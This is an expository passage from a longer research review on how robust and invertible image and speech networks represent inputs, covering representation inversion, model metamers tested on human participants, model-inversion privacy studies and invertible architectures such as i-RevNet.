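To invert a representation, Engstrom and colleagues started from another photograph or from random noise and took 10,000 gradient steps towards the target's representation. They limited the change to a length of 1,000, but this had no effect, because the largest possible distance between two images of this size, from all black to all white, is about 388.

On the robust network, the resulting images showed the main content of the target, whatever the starting image, but did not match it exactly. The published examples use randomly chosen test photographs, which is better than picking the best ones, but the researchers themselves judged that the images and their targets look alike. Testing whether other viewers recognise such images would need a separate experiment.

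A robust ResNet-50 compresses an image into 2,048 numbers, just as a standard one does, so many images must still share nearly the same representation. However, the ones that the search finds for the robust network look alike. The compression also rules out stable invertibility, because no continuous function can give every possible image its own list of 2,048 numbers. Engstrom and colleagues call robust representations "approximately invertible", meaning that one can recover an image's visible content from them.

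A robust network could still have had close matches just outside the small region that its training covers. To check, they limited the length of the change to r and measured how close the representation could get to the target's:

d(r) = min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of ‖R(x + δ) − R(t)‖₂ / ‖R(t)‖₂.

The search found a close match with a small r on the standard network, but on the robust network it found one only when r was much larger than the 3 used in training. Even with a small r, which left the robust network's representations far apart, the altered photograph showed some features of the target.

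This is evidence of shared meaning well beyond the training radius, but not proof, because the search only finds an upper bound on d(r). Another method might find a closer match that gradient descent missed.

Engstrom and colleagues also inverted images unlike the training data, both photographs from ImageNet categories outside the nine groups and structured random patterns, and the results again resembled the targets. The network therefore keeps visual information beyond what is needed to distinguish the nine groups.

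### Interpolation and single coordinates

Testing path coherence in a classifier requires an inversion at every point on the path. For two photographs x₁ and x₂, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the image x that minimises

‖λ·R(x₁) + (1 − λ)·R(x₂) − R(x)‖₂

for values of λ from 0 to 1. On the robust network, the images changed plausibly from one photograph to the other. A pixel-by-pixel blend of the same photographs shows two transparent, overlapping pictures. On the standard network, the search started from such blends and its results still looked much like them.

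This method works for any two photographs, whereas a GAN interpolates only between images that its generator can produce. However, the evidence is a set of examples, without a quantitative measure of smoothness like perceptual path length.

Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that make a single coordinate of the representation as large as possible. On the standard network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to interpret. On the robust network, maximising a coordinate produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, including noise. The feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most. This is a stricter test than ranking photographs, because the search can produce any image. When photographs were ranked in Szegedy's experiments, even random directions had seemed meaningful.

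Other researchers had made such pictures clearer for standard networks by adding random shifts, smoothing or other priors, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the coordinates of a standard network's next-to-last layer still did not correspond to clear concepts. They could also make simple edits to photographs with the robust network. They added stripes or red limbs to a photograph, while keeping its original content, by increasing one coordinate just until it exceeded all the others.

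### Robustness or natural-looking gradients

All these experiments follow gradients with respect to the image. A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following them changes the image in ways that make sense to people, such as adding visible features of a category while raising that category's score. Robust networks tend to have such gradients, which raises the question of whether robustness itself causes this alignment.

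For a linear function, robustness is hard to separate from having a gradient that points toward visible changes. The gradient of x₁ + 50·x₂ in the earlier example is (1, 50), so a search that follows it mostly changes x₂, which people can't see. Reducing the weight of 50 to zero makes the function robust to changes in x₂ and turns the gradient into (1, 0), so the search changes only x₁, which people can see. A deep network can have one property without the other, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny step and robustness concerns a whole region around the image.

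Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for aligned gradients in a network that had had no adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f with its average over noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + noise)],

where each pixel value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. With σ = 0.5 and changes of length up to 40, raising a category's score gave the image visible features of that category. The same search on a standard network did not.

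Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for aligned gradients. But smoothing also makes a network robust, so the experiment doesn't show that aligned gradients can occur without robustness. More noise makes the network more robust but less accurate. It also changed the pictures, which tended to show a single object at σ = 1 but had features scattered around the image at σ = 0.25. Pictures that started from random seeds often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for example, showed several overlapping dishes.

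Averaging gradients over noisy copies may remove some speckle, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Fort and Whitaker's search still gave no coherent picture when they averaged over noisy, shifted copies but left out their layers at many resolutions. Kaur and colleagues followed category scores rather than matching representations, so their result doesn't show that smoothed networks share all the properties that Engstrom and colleagues found.

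Training a network to have perceptually aligned gradients can also make it more robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) added a training term that rewards aligned gradients. The resulting networks were significantly more robust than ordinary ones, and robustness increased with better alignment. The same idea also improved existing forms of adversarial training. Since training for either property can produce the other, these experiments cannot establish that one is the underlying cause.

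*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that aligned gradients are closely linked to robustness against changes that move an image off the data manifold. If a classifier's output doesn't change when an image moves off the manifold, its gradient has no component in that direction. The gradient must then point along the manifold, towards other natural-looking images. The paper analyses the best possible classifier for given data and finds that the gradients of robust networks look similar to those that diffusion models use to turn noise into natural images.

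An inversion search that follows aligned gradients tends to make visible changes, so it may reach a recognisable match even if unrecognisable matches also exist. The inversion results therefore show that near-collisions between unlike images are harder to find in robust networks, but not how many remain.

### Accuracy and stability in current networks

Robust networks remain less accurate than standard ones on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared standard models with 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The table describes the most robust model in each test, and its last column gives the average loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs across all the robust models. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

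| Photographs and size of attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best standard model | Average loss against a standard model of matching design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
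| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

For about half the models, no figure existed for a standard version of the same design, so Bunzel used a similar one. This did not affect the ImageNet comparison. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

On ImageNet, the attack changes each pixel value by at most four brightness steps, yet it still turns a correct answer into a wrong one for about one photograph in six. Adversarial training has therefore greatly improved input stability but not fully achieved it.

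An attack can move a network's representation of an input a long way without changing the predicted label, and accuracy under attack doesn't measure that movement. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared accuracy under attack with movement of the representations in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Three were standard, and the rest had trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. The researchers mapped each network's representations into three dimensions and measured how far an attack moved them, as a fraction of the typical distance between two unaltered digits. They also checked how often the original digit was among the ten unaltered digits nearest to the altered one.

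One group of networks was trained against an attack that divides the gradient by its largest entry before scaling it. Averaged over all three attacks, their representations moved further than those of any other adversarially trained group at the three highest attack strengths. At the highest strength, they moved an average of 0.233 of the typical distance, and the original digit was among the ten nearest neighbours only 30% of the time. These networks had seemed the most robust because they lost the least accuracy under the attack used in their own training.

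Much of this disagreement comes from testing with attacks of different strengths. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full ε, while the attack used to train these networks changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε. At the same ε, a standard network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under the first attack and 5.5 under the second.

When Ismalej and colleagues attacked all the networks with the fast gradient sign method at the highest strength, the networks ranked in the same order by loss of accuracy and by how far their representations moved. Networks trained against that method lost 32.6 points of accuracy, and their representations moved by 0.206. The figures were 72.1 points and 0.300 for networks trained against the weaker attack, and 85.6 points and 0.414 for standard networks. Compared with standard networks, training against the weaker attack reduced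 the movement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. Measuring geometry can therefore reveal changes that accuracy misses, but comparing networks requires using the same attack on each. These networks had only two hidden layers and were trained on 1,000 digits, so the figures may not carry over to larger models.

### Leakage of training data

A latent space that people can interpret may also reveal more about the photographs used in training. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct what a person in its training data looks like. The attacker searches the latent space of a separate face generator for a code that produces a picture the classifier labels as that person. If the classifier relies on visible features, the picture is more likely to show the person's real features. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if an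 independent classifier also identifies the person in the picture.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested this idea by reversing adversarial training. To the ordinary loss, they added a second term:

L(θ, x, y) + λ·min over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y′),

where y′ is a different person's label. The new term teaches the network to change its answer in response to a tiny change in the image, so it relies more on non-robust features. They trained ten networks and applied the term to five of them, chosen at random. The rate of successful reconstruction fell from 84% to 6.5%.

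Memorisation does not seem to explain the leakage. A network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels yielded poor reconstructions. When Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training image, 59.2% of reconstructions still succeeded, compared with 63.4% for an undefended network of similar accuracy.

They then compared 18 classifiers, some undefended and the rest using one of three defences meant to limit how much a network's representations or outputs depend on its training images. Accuracy on ordinary images and under very small attacks predicted the reconstruction rate with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the model had four predictors and only 18 classifiers to fit, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is. The relationship also didn't hold for defences that disrupt the gradients an attacker follows.

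Later that year, the same three researchers questioned this exception in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). They changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, which raised the success rate against one gradient-disrupting defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. This suggests that the defence had mainly blocked one version of the attack and left the information in the network. The reversed adversarial training still resisted the new attack, which succeeded about 6% of the time on both sets of faces.

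Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship to undefended networks and the original three defences, then used it to predict leakage for other defences and training methods. When they used the stronger attacks and judged the reconstructions with a robust network, the pseudo-R² on these new cases rose from 0.598 to 0.740. The trade-off between privacy and robustness is limited to certain defences in the first paper, but applies more widely, though less precisely, in the second.

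They suggest that aligned gradients may explain the trade-off, because the attacker can only make changes that the face generator can produce. But a direct measure of how well the gradients matched those changes predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the new cases. The poor prediction is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the measure depends on the path of a particular attack.

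Whether adversarial training itself increases leakage depends on which version of the independent classifier evaluates the reconstructions. The table shows how often each of the two versions identified the right person in the same reconstructions, made with the original attack.

| Network under attack | Standard judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarially trained, smaller changes | 67.6% | 93.4% |
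| Adversarially trained, larger changes | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training reduced leakage when measured by the usual judge, but roughly doubled it when measured by the robust one. Each judge may give higher scores to pictures built from the kind of features it uses, and Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth. A third measure uses another face-recognition network to compute the distance between the pictures and real photographs of the person, with a lower value meaning a closer likeness. The distance was 0.806 for the undefended network, 0.758 after adversarial training with smaller changes and 0.849 after training with larger ones, so it doesn't settle the question.

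## Can people recognise the images a network treats as the same?

Much of the evidence so far about what inverted images look like comes from researchers inspecting their own pictures. Vision science has a more controlled test, based on a method for finding out what the human eye and brain treat as the same.

### Metamers in human vision

Two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look identical. A computer screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and the mixture can look exactly like pure yellow light. Light has a separate strength at every wavelength, but human colour vision relies on only three types of cone cell, so the eye reduces each light to three numbers. Any two lights that give the same three numbers look the same.

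Vision scientists call physically different stimuli metamers if a given system processes them as equivalent. Metamers for human vision are collisions, in the sense used above. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) describes how colour metamers helped to reveal the eye's three types of colour sensor, and how later researchers used metamers to study texture and peripheral vision.

### Making metamers for a network

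Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks that recognise images or speech, using a method that Feather had introduced with other colleagues in 2019. They chose a natural image or sound and a layer of the network, started from random noise, and took 24,000 gradient steps to minimise

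‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A holds the natural input's activations at that layer and A′ holds the new input's. The result is a model metamer. This is representation inversion, and Feather and colleagues deliberately used no prior.

Each layer in these networks uses only the output of earlier layers. If two images produce nearly the same output at one layer, the match carries over to all later layers and to the final label, though the images' outputs may still differ at earlier layers. The set of metamers can only grow with depth, because later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer has discarded.

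The search never makes a metamer's activations match the original's exactly, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for accepting a metamer. The activations had to match more closely, on each of three measures, than those of a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give the metamer and the original the same label. The correlation between the two sets of activations was usually close to 1.

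Participants only had to name the metamer's category, not find it indistinguishable from the original. People can easily tell a bright photograph of a cup from a dark one, but it would be unfair to fault a network for ignoring the difference if its only task is to recognise cups. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the test is easy to pass for the wrong reason, since a "network" that just copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

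### The image and word experiments

Feather and colleagues ran 12 online image experiments with a total of 270 participants. For each of 400 photographs, a participant normally saw either the photograph or one of its metamers, never both. The image appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and the participant then chose from icons for 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and chair. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. People recognised about 89% of natural photographs in an earlier laboratory version and at least as many online.

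People recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last ones. This happened with all ten networks in the main comparison, including five trained on larger data sets. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs.

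The sound experiments used two speech networks, which both begin by computing a cochleagram. This shows the strength of each frequency over time, roughly as the inner ear does. Across the experiments, 120 participants listened to two-second clips and typed the word they heard in the middle of each, choosing from 793 words. In the laboratory, people had identified about 86% of words in natural speech. Metamers from the late layers sounded like noise, and people again recognised far fewer of them than from the early ones.

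These results contradict even a weak form of shared meaning, which requires only that people put inputs with nearly the same representation in the same category. They also go further than the near-collisions of Sabour and colleagues, who started from a photograph of something else and limited the changes to it. Feather's search started from noise and could move freely towards the original, yet it usually ended at an image that people could not recognise.

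### Changing the training

Training with labels might make metamers unrecognisable, since a classifier doesn't need to keep information that doesn't affect its answer. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels to give different crops of the same photograph similar representations. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but recognition still approached chance at the final layers.

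Another possible cause is that image classifiers rely on texture more than people do. Training on photographs repainted in other styles makes a network depend more on shape, but it made no detectable difference to how well people recognised the metamers of either ResNet-50 or AlexNet.

Adversarial training made metamers considerably more recognisable. People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those of standard ones, which supports what Engstrom and colleagues had reported from their own inspection. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to the search also made a standard AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, but still less so than those of an adversarially trained network. For speech, attacking the cochleagram during training helped more than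 attacking the sound wave.

Even with these changes, late-layer metamers remained less recognisable than natural images and sounds in every network. The 16-way task probably overstates how recognisable they are, because someone can pick the right icon for a badly distorted picture.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks that process graphs (sets of points joined by links). They found inputs with very different links or point features that produced nearly the same activations. Changing the networks' design and training only partly reduced the problem. They measured the differences with similarity formulas, so their results are weaker evidence of what people would recognise.

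### Robustness does not predict recognisability

Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness is not clearly linked to more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and people's recognition of metamers from the final layer. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

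How often people recognised metamers also differed between two variants of AlexNet that were about equally robust, even against attacks like those of Sabour and colleagues. One, LowpassAlexNet, blurs its activations before reducing their resolution, so that fine detail doesn't turn into false coarse patterns. The other, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. People recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often, though most of the improvement was at intermediate layers, with little at the final ones.

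Tests of adversarial robustness and tests with metamers can give different results. Robustness measures whether a network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly, while metamers test whether images the network treats as the same also mean the same thing to people. A network that returns zero for every input is perfectly robust, but every image is a metamer of every other.

How recognisable a network's metamers were also had little to do with how well the network predicted brain activity. Four of the first five image networks ranked among the top 11 on a brain-prediction benchmark at the time of the experiments, but their late-layer metamers were unrecognisable. Correlations between the two measures were modest at best, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

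### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. These networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. People largely recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Recognition by people and by other networks was strongly correlated across 219 layers of the image networks and 144 layers of the speech networks.

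This suggests that much of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network, as Sabour's near-collisions mostly were. If the task required ignoring these differences, other networks trained on it should ignore them too. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these network-specific invariances, since it makes a network's metamers easier for other networks to recognise.

People might have private invariances of their own, in which case the failure would be normal for any system that recognises things. Nobody can run this search on a brain, because the search needs all the activations and their gradients. Feather and colleagues doubt this explanation because simple changes to the networks' design and training made their invariances much less peculiar, so a recognition system doesn't seem to need such peculiar invariances.

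Kamao and colleagues search for human metamers more directly. They use a robust ResNet-50 only to choose directions in which to alter a photograph, then adjust the size of the change according to whether a participant can tell the result from the original. People were worse at noticing changes to texture statistics from an early layer than changes to texture statistics from late layers. Kamao and colleagues take this to mean that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, whereas Feather's metamers suggest that the match is worse in the late layers. The results are compatible because Kamao's participants judged whether images looked identical, while Feather's only had to name what they saw.

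### Matching several networks at once

Feather and colleagues note that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. This could distort comparisons between networks, but a single unrecognisable match is still enough to disprove the strict claim that images a network treats as the same always share a meaning.

If unrecognisable metamers come from invariances specific to one network, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted an image for ten steps towards a match in one network, then ten in the next, and repeated the cycle until they had taken 40,000 steps. They matched layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

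Late-layer metamers from single networks were unrecognisable, as in Feather's experiments. But images made to match four standard convolutional networks at once were recognisable, as were images made to match three robust ones. The four standard networks ranged from AlexNet to the much newer ConvNeXt, so the shared invariances are not limited to one design.

The method worked less well with transformers. A set of four standard transformers produced images that looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Four robust transformers produced images that looked natural but were also hard to recognise. The private-invariance explanation therefore seems incomplete, because networks of one type may also share invariances that other networks lack.

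Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability with classifiers and image-quality formulas instead of human participants. Feather's results give some reason to trust classifiers as a substitute, but people might still disagree with the classifiers about these images. The ensemble search also cannot show that any one network's representation has shared meaning. It is limited to images that match in all the networks, so it excludes the unrecognisable images that match in just one. Fort and Whitaker's search, which averaged over three CLIP models, has the same limitation.

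### Preserving one score instead of a whole layer

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) asked how much an image can change while the network's score for one category, such as "cup", stays high. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, looks for an image that gets about the same category score as a reference photograph but whose representation at a chosen layer is as far as possible from the photograph's.

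The search starts with random codes of 4,096 numbers, which a separate image generator turns into pictures. Each round, it scores 50 pictures on both goals, gives the top rank to pictures that no other picture beats on both, and creates new codes based on the best 30%. It runs for at most 500 rounds. The search needs only a system's responses, not its gradients, so researchers could in principle use it on neurons in a living brain.

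Tausani and colleagues showed the resulting images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from 12 categories. People recognised images made with a robust ResNet-50 more often than those made with a standard one. The standard network's most recognisable images came from changing the activations in a late layer as much as possible, while the robust network's came from changing the pixels as much as possible. Changing the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, whereas changing a late layer tended to alter the viewpoint or the number of objects.

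They also compared these images with metamers of the same photographs by testing both on six other network designs, each in a standard and a robust version. The table shows how often these networks classified the images correctly. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

| Network and layer | Metamers, standard judges | Metamers, robust judges | Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard judges | Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust judges |
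|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% | 39.7% | 22.4% |
| Standard, middle layer | 93.9% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Standard, late layer | 31.0% | 12.1% | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| Robust, pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Robust, middle layer | 99.7% | 98.5% | 72.2% | 85.7% |
| Robust, late layer | 99.4% | 99.0% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

At the late layer of the standard network, the judges recognised the Stretch-and-Squeeze images far more often than the metamers. But a metamer has to match thousands of activations, while a Stretch-and-Squeeze image only has to preserve one score. At this layer, the Stretch-and-Squeeze images were an average distance of 858 from their reference photographs, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same category. Their recognisability shows that a standard network's score for a category can stay high across a wide variety of recognisable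 pictures. It is not evidence for shared meaning, because the images are not near-collisions.

The generator also helps, because it learned from naturalistic images and steers the search away from noise. But it can't be the whole explanation. The search used the same generator when it stretched the pixels, and robust judges then recognised only 22.4% of the standard network's images.

In the standard network's late layer, the average distance between the metamers in this comparison and their reference photographs was 357, only slightly less than the 385 between photographs of the same category. In the robust network, the corresponding distances were about 8 and 239. The standard network's metamers were poor matches by this measure, so the low scores of 31.0% and 12.1% are weaker evidence about near-collisions than Feather's results, which come from metamers that had to pass explicit tests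 of how well they matched.

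## Networks built to be invertible

Ordinary classifiers have collisions because they discard information. Some networks are designed to preserve all of it, so every input has its own representation. A short calculation recovers the input from that representation, without the searches and priors used in the earlier inversion experiments. These networks are therefore injective by design, which is the first half of stable invertibility, but injectivity does not guarantee the other properties.

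### Coupling layers

A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x_A and x_B, and changes only one of them. The additive version computes

y_A = x_A
y_B = x_B + t(x_A),

where t can be any function, including a neural network that nobody could invert. The inverse never has to undo t. It has an exact copy of x_A, so it computes t again and subtracts:

x_A = y_A
x_B = y_B − t(y_A).

Suppose the input is (3, 5) and t(x) = x². The output is (3, 5 + 3²) = (3, 14). Subtracting 3² from 14 recovers the 5, even though squaring can't be undone (3 and −3 have the same square). The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts, so that both change.

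The affine version also rescales the second part:

y_B = x_B·g(s(x_A)) + t(x_A), with the inverse x_B = (y_B − t(y_A)) / g(s(y_A)).

Here s is another network and g is a function that is never zero, such as the exponential. Layers of both kinds are common in normalizing flows, such as the well-known Glow. These generative models turn images into codes with a simple distribution and run backwards to make new images.

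### Invertible residual blocks

Many image classifiers, including ResNet-50, consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: y = x + g(x). An ordinary block can send two different inputs to the same output. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) showed that this cannot happen if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, which means that g always brings two different inputs closer together. If two different inputs x and x′ had the same output, then x − x′ would equal g(x′) − g(x), so g would have to keep them the same distance apart, which contradicts the condition.

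There is no formula for the inverse, but one can find it by starting from x⁰ = y and repeating

xⁱ⁺¹ = y − g(xⁱ).

Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most L. With g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the sequence starts 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625 and approaches the right answer, 2. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps are usually enough for a small error.

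To keep L below 1, Behrmann's team estimated the largest singular value of each weight matrix during training and scaled the matrix down where necessary. The activation functions must not stretch distances either. Luo describes LipSwish, an activation function made for this purpose, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Kim and colleagues used the same condition to design an invertible form of self-attention.

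Behrmann and colleagues report that networks with this restriction classified handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 about as well as ordinary networks. The restriction also limits how unstable the inverse can be, because the inverse of one block stretches distances by at most a factor of 1/(1 − L). These limits multiply across blocks, so for ten blocks with L = 0.9 the guarantee is weak, allowing a stretch of up to 10¹⁰, though the actual stretch may be far smaller.

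### Accuracy without losing information

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) tested the belief, then common among researchers, that a network recognises objects by gradually discarding whatever is irrelevant to the task. The test used ImageNet and a network made of additive coupling layers. An ordinary network shrinks the image, for example by keeping only the largest of four neighbouring values. i-RevNet instead moves the four values into four separate channels, so the image's width and height shrink but no values are lost. Only the last step, which averages over positions and computes the 1,000 category scores, loses information.

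| Network | Error on ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, partly reversible | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 26.7% | 29 million |

The injective version pads the image with zeros, so its representations contain about 300,000 numbers, twice as many as the image. It matches the ResNet's accuracy but has seven times as many weights. In the bijective version, the representation is the same size as the image, and every list of that many numbers represents exactly one image. Its error rate is two percentage points higher than the ResNet's.

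A network therefore does not need to discard information before the last step to achieve good accuracy. The representations also became better organised with depth. On 100 ImageNet categories, labelling a photograph by its nearest neighbour became more accurate at each successive stage, much as in an ordinary ResNet. A network can thus bring photographs of the same category closer together while keeping a distinct representation of each one.

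Turning a photograph into its representation and back changed it by only about three parts in a million. But this test involves only rounding errors, and larger errors in the representation may distort the photograph more. For a typical photograph, about 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 independent directions accounted for 97% of the network's response to small changes, measured by the squared singular values. The network shrinks changes along most of the other directions, so the inverse must magnify them.

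An exact inverse also allows a direct test of path coherence in a classifier, because it can compute the one image that corresponds to each point on the straight line between two representations. Jacobsen's team decoded such lines between pairs of faces, textures and ImageNet photographs. Most of the images in between were recognisable, but they were noisy even when the two originals differed only slightly. Some changes, such as the rotation of an object in three dimensions, seemed to follow the line fairly well. There are only a handful of examples, but they look worse than interpolations from generative models, whose training, unlike a classifier's, also covers the points in between.

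### The same scores for a different picture

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an invertible network to find out what a classifier ignores. They removed the lossy last step, so that the category scores were some of the coordinates of the invertible output. The classifier's answer depends only on these coordinates, labelled z_s, and not on the remaining ones, labelled z_n. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of two standard networks, ResNet-50 (24.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

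They then took z_s from one photograph and z_n from another, and ran the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s of the first, z_n of the second).

The new image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 categories. These images were usually close to natural photographs, with occasional coloured blotches. Unlike Feather's late-layer metamers, which looked like noise, they show a recognisable object of the wrong kind. Making one takes a single backward pass instead of thousands of gradient steps.

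The same failure occurs in an ordinary ResNet-152. A gradient search with no limit on how much it could change the image produced images with different content but nearly the same scores. Some matches are unavoidable when a network reduces a photograph to 1,000 scores, but the scores restrict the image's content surprisingly little.

#### What cross-entropy leaves out

Jacobsen's team blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once p is close to 1 on the training images, using more of the evidence can barely lower the loss.

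They illustrate this with points on a small and a large sphere with the same centre. A classifier can ignore one coordinate, compute the distance from the centre using the others, and still assign every test point to the correct sphere. But changing only the ignored coordinate can move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the classifier's output.

The argument can be put in terms of mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about the label y. Since the network loses nothing, the information in an image x divides into

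I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Training raises the first term. When the scores determine the label, the second term is zero because z_n adds no further information about it. But z_n may still contain a second copy of the label information. On handwritten digits, a separate classifier given only z_n misclassified 0.34% of test images, slightly fewer than the 0.39% misclassified using the scores. When the two copies disagree, as in the swapped images, the network's label comes from the scores, while people choose the label that matches z_n.

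The remedy is to remove the second copy. A second classifier tries to read the label from z_n, while the main network learns to make it fail:

min over θ, max over φ of E[ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ],

where θ are the weights of the main network and φ those of the second classifier. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to vary independently. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if z_n ends up with no information about the label, the scores keep all of it even after the images change, provided that the change doesn't make z_n informative, alone or in combination with z_s.

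After this training, swapping z_n changed the style of a handwritten digit but not which digit it was, and the ordinary error rate stayed at 0.38%. The error rate of a classifier using only z_n rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Jacobsen's team take this to mean that most of the information is gone. But the classifier was still right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, so the theorem's condition was not met.

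They also trained networks on images of digits with a built-in shortcut, either a single pixel whose position revealed the digit or a background texture that matched it. In the test images, the pixel was missing or the textures were shuffled.

| Network and training | Error without the pixel | Error with shuffled textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
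| Invertible network, with the remedy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

With the remedy, the network relied less on the shortcut but still misclassified more than a third of the digits when one pixel was removed from each.

### Resisting small changes and noticing real ones

Ordinary adversarial examples work because a classifier is too sensitive to some changes, whereas the swapped images work because it is not sensitive enough to others. Adversarial training reduces the excess sensitivity but can make the insensitivity worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that robust classifiers are more likely than undefended ones to miss a real change in an image's content. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained this effect and tested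 it with human participants.

The conflict comes from measuring changes by pixel distance. In one of the paper's examples, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch visible. A classifier that keeps its answer under every change of that length will still label the pineapple a goldfinch. If it resists only shorter changes, longer ones that leave the goldfinch intact may still fool it. A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but it would have to place every image closer to all the images in its own category than to any image in another. With such a measure, one could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled image, so finding it is as hard as classifying the images.

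Tramèr's team used handwritten digits, the only images on which networks could withstand large changes. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original to look more like that image, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the images altered by the algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand.

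One network in the test came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatic alterations, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it defines the correct label as the original one, even when the change has turned the digit into another.

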